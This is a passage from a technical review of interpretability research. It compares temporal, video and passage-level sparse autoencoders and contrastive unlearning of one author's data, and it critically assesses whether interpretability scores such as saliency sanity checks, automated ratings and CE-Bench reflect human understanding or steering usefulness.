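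In another test, they used the features to compare the answers people chose with those they rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. Some features that were more active in rejected answers concerned crime and violence. Others, such as "legal and formal language", led the researchers to notice that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for chosen ones. The Matryoshka autoencoder instead highlighted features such as bicycle components. Yet the 15 temporal features with the largest differences still included "the word the", the kind of feature that prompted the complaint.

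### Isolating the contrast

Bhalla and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on Pythia to find out which parts mattered. Each number in the table is the change from the standard temporal autoencoder. The classifiers used only five features.

| Change | Subject | Question | Part of speech | High-level smoothness (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference instead of contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
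| Pair with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| A tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The first row is the most direct evidence that the contrast matters. A penalty on the squared difference between neighbours also uses word order but has no negatives. With it, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question.

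Oddly, replacing the contrast made the features less smooth, raising the smoothness score from 0.09 to about 0.16 (lower is smoother). The Matryoshka autoencoder scored 0.12 without any penalty to keep neighbours alike. The new penalty may have been too weak or badly tuned, and Bhalla and colleagues do not report results for other strengths. Unlike the cosine, the squared difference also depends on the size of the features, so keeping the cosine and removing only the negatives would have been a cleaner test.

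The second row shows that the choice of pairs affects what the features encode. When the positive came from a random position among the previous 25 or so tokens, the features held more information about the question and less about parts of speech. Neighbouring tokens provide the positives here, as crops and colour distortion do for image encoders.

Luo and colleagues obtained slow features without any contrastive term. In their method, each feature carries over part of its previous value:

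new value = λ × previous value + (1 − λ) × current activation

With λ = 0.9, about 35% of a feature's value remains after ten tokens. The network learns a separate λ for each feature from the reconstruction error alone. If remembering a topic helps to reconstruct later tokens, λ for that feature rises. The slowest features predicted the current subject almost as well as features selected using the subject labels. The high-level temporal features showed only limited separation between subjects.

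This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its features combine information from many tokens. Between 400 and 500 of its features had non-zero values at a time, compared with about 20 in the temporal autoencoder. The comparison still suggests that the benefit comes largely from using the order of the text, and that contrastive learning is one of several ways to use it.

### Video features

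Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to video. They divided each frame into small patches and treated the features of the same patch in consecutive frames as a positive pair. The table gives results for the image encoder DINOv2 on clips of people handling objects. Frame-to-frame correlation measures how steady the features are, and action accuracy comes from a linear probe.

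| | Variance explained (R²) | Frame-to-frame correlation | Action accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own features | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| Standard, smoothed after training | – | 0.280 | 7.1 |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Temporal with Matryoshka groups, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

The contrastive term competes with reconstruction. As Dokme and Vishwanath gave it more weight, the features became steadier but explained less of the original activation. This drop was much larger than in the language models, where variance explained fell by at most 0.01. One reason may be that the basic video version applies the contrast to all features, whereas the language version exempts 80% of them, so those features can represent what changes.

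Part of the temporal autoencoder's disadvantage may also come from the training set-up. The standard autoencoder trained on batches of 4,096 patches, and the temporal one on batches of eight clips, or 32,768 patches. With the same number of epochs, the temporal autoencoder therefore received an eighth as many updates.

Averaging a standard autoencoder's features over time after training (the smoothed features in the third row) greatly reduced action accuracy, while contrastive training raised it slightly, so the contrastive term did more than smooth the features. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the clips that activate a feature are, fell slightly from 0.359 to 0.337, so the features did not become more uniform in meaning. With VideoMAE, an encoder already trained on video, the contrastive term made almost no difference to action accuracy.

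### From tokens to passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that temporal sparse autoencoders still have to use some features for wording and formatting because they are trained to reconstruct every token. They instead average the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which the language model processes separately. Neither uses a contrastive loss.

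The researchers trained all the methods on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with one billion tokens of text. They then sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and asked a language model whether each one followed a meaning rather than a particular word or format. The share that did was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the temporal autoencoder.

The sample does not show whether the high-level temporal features improved, because about four fifths of it would have come from the low-level group. If they did improve, the low-level features must have become correspondingly worse, since the total did not rise. The smoothness results showed the same pattern.

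The temporal autoencoder did better than BatchTopK at retrieval. Given a passage, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates, even though the two shared few words. The right passage was in the top five 64.1% of the time with the temporal autoencoder and 77.0% with Cross-Chunk.

The temporal autoencoder had its worst result on a test of reasoning features. Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect forms of reasoning such as backtracking, which means abandoning one plan to try another. The temporal autoencoder found the most examples in the original passages. The researchers then rewrote some passages to remove telltale words such as "wait" while preserving the reasoning, and others to remove the reasoning but leave the words. On these rewrites, the temporal autoencoder's average of correct detections and correct rejections was 25.9%, compared with 46.6%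 for BatchTopK. A feature that never responded would score 50%, so the temporal features were evidently responding to the words.

The test was particularly hard for the two token-level methods, because the misleading passages had to include the words that had activated their features. The researchers also used a contrastive temperature of 0.1, whereas the original loss in effect uses 1. Still, making features consistent between neighbouring tokens clearly does not stop them from depending on particular words.

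### Forgetting one author

Contrastive terms can also help find features for one narrow target. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, wanted to remove information about one author from a language model without damaging what it had learned about others. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors.

They argue that standard sparse autoencoders do badly at this because reconstruction rewards features in proportion to how much variation each explains. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of the background activations had 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target activations after the background was removed. At that ratio, explaining an extra 1% of the background reduces the error about three times as much as explaining the whole target.

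Zehavi and colleagues rewrote the facts about each author in many ways and treated tokens from these versions as positives. The negatives came from texts about authors to be kept and from general text. They measured a feature's selectivity as its average activation on the target divided by its average on the background. Mean selectivity for the five most selective features was about 1.9 with reconstruction and sparsity alone, and about 4.0 with a contrastive term. It reached 24.5 when they also split the features into a shared block and a target block.

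The contrastive loss trains something close to selectivity, but the researchers also tested the features by subtracting them from the model's activations. For the same amount of forgetting, the contrastive versions preserved more of the model's other abilities than the standard sparse autoencoder. The split version was competitive with methods that change the model's weights.

This is good evidence that the combined method finds more useful features, but the contrastive training also had labels for which author each text was about, and the standard training did not. A non-contrastive penalty on target features that respond to background text could use the same labels, and comparing the two would show how much the contrast itself adds. The tests covered only small models. The combined method also filters out facts only while the model runs and leaves them in its weights, so anyone who could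 remove the filter could recover them.

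## Whether interpretability scores track human understanding and practical use

Most of the evidence that regularisers and contrastive terms improve interpretability consists of scores, such as the share of features equal to zero or the share of a heatmap that falls on an object. A higher score matters only if people also understand the network better or can do more with it. Studies of the scores give some reason to doubt that higher scores bring these benefits. For example, sparse autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are only slightly better for steering a language model.

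### Why images alone do not reveal their factors

Suppose a set of images shows circles whose horizontal position and size vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can tell from such images alone whether it has found these two factors or a mixture of them. This is because we can mix any two or more independent factors in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every factor, yet the coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors.

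The proof constructs the scrambling in four steps:

1. Convert each factor to a percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result, which does not change its distribution.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Here is what happens to two circles that differ only in size.

| | Circle A | Circle B |
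|---|---|---|
| True position and size | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.84) |
| Matching normal values | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After a 45-degree turn | (0, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Scrambled coordinates | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Both scrambled coordinates change even though only one factor changed. A program that unscrambles the coordinates and then draws the circle would produce the same collection of images, so the images give no evidence for one description over the other. Disentanglement therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model has to be biased towards some solutions, and those solutions have to be the right ones for the data.

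Real images may have enough structure for this to work, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A small difference between two methods, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

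### What pairs can and cannot reveal

Contrastive learning has more information to use because it compares pairs. If we know that circles A and B differ in only one factor, we can reject the scrambled coordinates, since both change. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that pairs like this can be enough to recover every factor separately, up to their order and scale of measurement. This requires knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones. In experiments with autoencoders, the team estimated that number from the data and reliably learned disentangled features on several benchmarks.

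Their theorem has a condition that the usual crops and colour changes do not meet. Each pair holds some factors fixed, and for every factor there must be some chance that two randomly chosen pairs both hold it fixed and have no other fixed factor in common. But two crops of a dog photograph always show the same ear shape and coat length. Since every pair holds both factors fixed, we could scramble the two together, as with the circles, and the pairs would look no different. For this situation, Rusak and colleagues cite a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which guarantees only that the unchanging factors are recovered as a block.

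Their own theorem for AnInfoNCE, a variant of InfoNCE with a weight for each dimension, goes further by using differences in how much the factors vary. Factors that vary by different amounts can be separated, while those that vary equally can still be rotated among themselves. In the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues for ordinary InfoNCE, all the factors vary equally, so the whole representation can still be rotated. Pairs therefore rule out many scrambled solutions, but which ones they rule out depends on how we choose the pairs.

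### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map can look convincing without explaining the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. They also trained new networks to memorise shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

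| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | channels weighted by their effect on the class score | map changes |
| Guided Backprop | gradient, with negative values removed on the way back through each ReLU | almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | almost no change |
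| Integrated gradients | gradients averaged over scaled copies of the image, multiplied by the image | signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |

The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients keep the outline of a bird because the method multiplies gradients by the image, which contains the bird regardless of the network's weights.

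Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could explain these results. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a sound method could highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backprop now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed the test, so the result was no reason to prefer either.

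Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. A method scores well on the test when its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, so pure noise can easily score well. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful map should still mark as unimportant anything those lower layers do not respond to, such as the surface of a lake. Guided Backprop did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test but much better when the researchers covered important regions and measured the effect on the prediction.

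Neither reply disputes that an explanation should depend on the network. The test is best used to flag a method as suspect, not to rank methods. Recent work such as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other measures.

Grad-CAM passed, which supports its use in the studies of supervised contrastive learning and heatmap consistency. But a map could still score well on some of the measures in those studies without depending on the network, for example by marking the centre of every image.

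### Predicting what a unit responds to

We can test understanding more directly by asking people to predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants studied images that activated a unit strongly or weakly and then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Larger networks, larger datasets, newer architectures and different training schemes did not make units easier to predict.

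The study also found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it, which casts doubt on methods that treat zeros as a sign of interpretability. However, the study compared existing networks, and comparing the same network with and without a sparsity penalty could still show an effect.

Colin and colleagues did find that networks trained on class labels scored higher than CLIP and DINO. They tested directions found by sparse autoencoders rather than the networks' own units, which may be why the results differ. Neither set of experiments suggests that contrastive training by itself makes features easier for people to predict.

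Automated scores can agree with human judgements to some extent. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces measures of how clear, similar or mixed a unit's example images are, and separate user studies found that these measures matched human perception. Training with a sparsity loss improved scores on these measures overall. This is evidence for sparsity, but the user studies did not test whether people found the sparser network easier to understand. A measure that works for ordinary networks may work less well once training has changed the kind of features it is applied to. Agreement with people also varies between scores. Chiaburu and colleagues found none for several established metrics on image autoencoders.

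### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the interpretability of sparse autoencoders with their usefulness for steering a language model's output. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the same kind of automated score used in the tests of temporal sparse autoencoders. To assess steering, a judge rated whether the resulting text contained the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

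Kendall's τ between the autoencoders' rankings on interpretability and on steering was 0.298, on a scale from −1 (the rankings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship depended on how many features were active for each token.

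| Active features per token (approximate) | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each column covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first result is clearly different from zero. The average across the columns is 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Some of the overall association may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores.

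Wang and colleagues suggest that the association is weak because many features have little effect on the model's output, even when they are easy to describe. Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model, on a scale from 0 to 2, and more than doubled it on the other two models. A feature's effect on the output is evidently a better guide to steering than the autoencoder's interpretability score.

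They also report that the link with interpretability disappears after this selection, with a τ of −0.07. But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the final steering score, and an autoencoder that steered badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain. The interpretability score also described the whole autoencoder, not the selected features. So we don't know whether, among features that affect the output, the more interpretable ones steer better.

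None of the 90 autoencoders had a contrastive term. Still, the weak link between interpretability scores and steering performance is consistent with the results for temporal sparse autoencoders, which steered better than their controls but did not score higher on automated interpretability.

### CE-Bench

Automated interpretability scores need a language model as a judge, which makes them costly and hard to reproduce exactly. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, replaced the judge with 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. The stories in a pair describe opposites. One features an immensely powerful computer, for instance, and the other a device that cannot add two numbers. The score has three parts:

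- The contrastive part is the largest difference in any feature's average activity between the two stories.
- The independence part is the largest difference between a feature's activity on this pair and its average over all pairs.
- A penalty lowers the score of autoencoders with more active features.

The word "contrastive" refers to the stories here, and the benchmark does not involve a contrastive loss.

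Across 48 autoencoders, CE-Bench's scores had a rank correlation with the automated interpretability scores from SAEBench, an existing benchmark, of 0.55 without the penalty and 0.71 with it. Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty's weight to maximise this correlation, apparently on the same autoencoders, so the second figure is probably somewhat too high. They recommend CE-Bench as a low-compute filter during development, alongside other measures, and it seems well suited to that.

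The score is less useful as evidence of understanding. It is compared with another automated score, which is only weakly linked to steering. Each of its first two parts also depends on a single feature per story pair, so thousands of other features could be unreadable without affecting the score. And because the penalty counts active features, a method can score higher by reducing their number, even if the remaining features are no easier to understand.

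### The circularity argument

The same difficulty affects many of the regularisers. We can put it as an argument:

1. A regulariser rewards some property, such as zeros or stability.
2. The interpretability score measures that property or something very close to it.
3. Training usually increases what it rewards.
4. The score would therefore rise whether or not people understood the features better.

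If all this is true, a higher score shows that the optimisation succeeded but is little evidence of whether human understanding improved.

The second premise does most of the work, and it is truer of some experiments than of others.

| Method | What training encourages | Score | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative contrastive learning | zeros | share of zeros | practically the same |
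| Temporal sparse autoencoder | similar features for neighbouring tokens | smoothness | very close |
| Temporal sparse autoencoder | similar features for neighbouring tokens | recognising an exam question's subject | related but distinct |
| Heatmap consistency | Grad-CAM maps that move with the image | object overlap with another attribution method | more distant |

In the last row, the gain was far smaller than the gain for Grad-CAM itself, so much of the improvement may be specific to the maps used in training. Class consistency is a less clear case because setting faint values to zero raises it automatically, but the remaining activity still has to correspond to the classes.

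A penalty can improve one property of a representation while worsening a closely related one. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made an autoencoder's noisy features less correlated, as intended. But the average values of those features, which users normally take instead of the noisy ones, generally became more correlated. The main exception was a method that directly penalised correlations between the averages.

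The best reply to the objection that these measurements are circular is that sparsity and stability are useful in themselves, and for some purposes they are the goal. Inspecting 20 active features is less work for an analyst than inspecting 2,000. Non-negative features also made it possible to discard three quarters of the dimensions without harming image retrieval. If a heatmap changes when we add noise too faint to see, it is hard to know what to conclude from it.

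This reply works, but it supports a narrower claim. Twenty features are quicker to inspect than 2,000 even if we understand none of them, and a stable map can be consistently wrong. Researchers who want to claim more than quick inspection or stability need a test on which those two properties alone would not produce a good score.

### Separating the property from understanding

One could test a sparsity regulariser by comparing three sets of features: those of the regularised encoder, those of an ordinary encoder with the smallest values set to zero until they are equally sparse, and a randomly rotated version of the ordinary features with small values zeroed in the same way. People would see images that activate a randomly chosen feature and predict which of two similar new images also activates it. If they did equally well with the first two sets, the regulariser would have made the features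 no easier to understand than zeroing small values does.

The rotated set shows how much of a score comes from the procedure itself. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows why such a control is needed. The tuned lens, which translates a language model's intermediate activations into predicted words, produced higher interpretability scores than an earlier method. But the scores also rose for randomly generated matrices, so a comparison without this control would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

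A second experiment could test practical use by planting a shortcut in the training data, as Dembinsky and colleagues did, and asking people to find it using either regularised or ordinary features. Participants would then predict what the network does without the shortcut. Greater speed alone would show only that regularised features save time, but more accurate predictions as well would be good evidence that they improve understanding.
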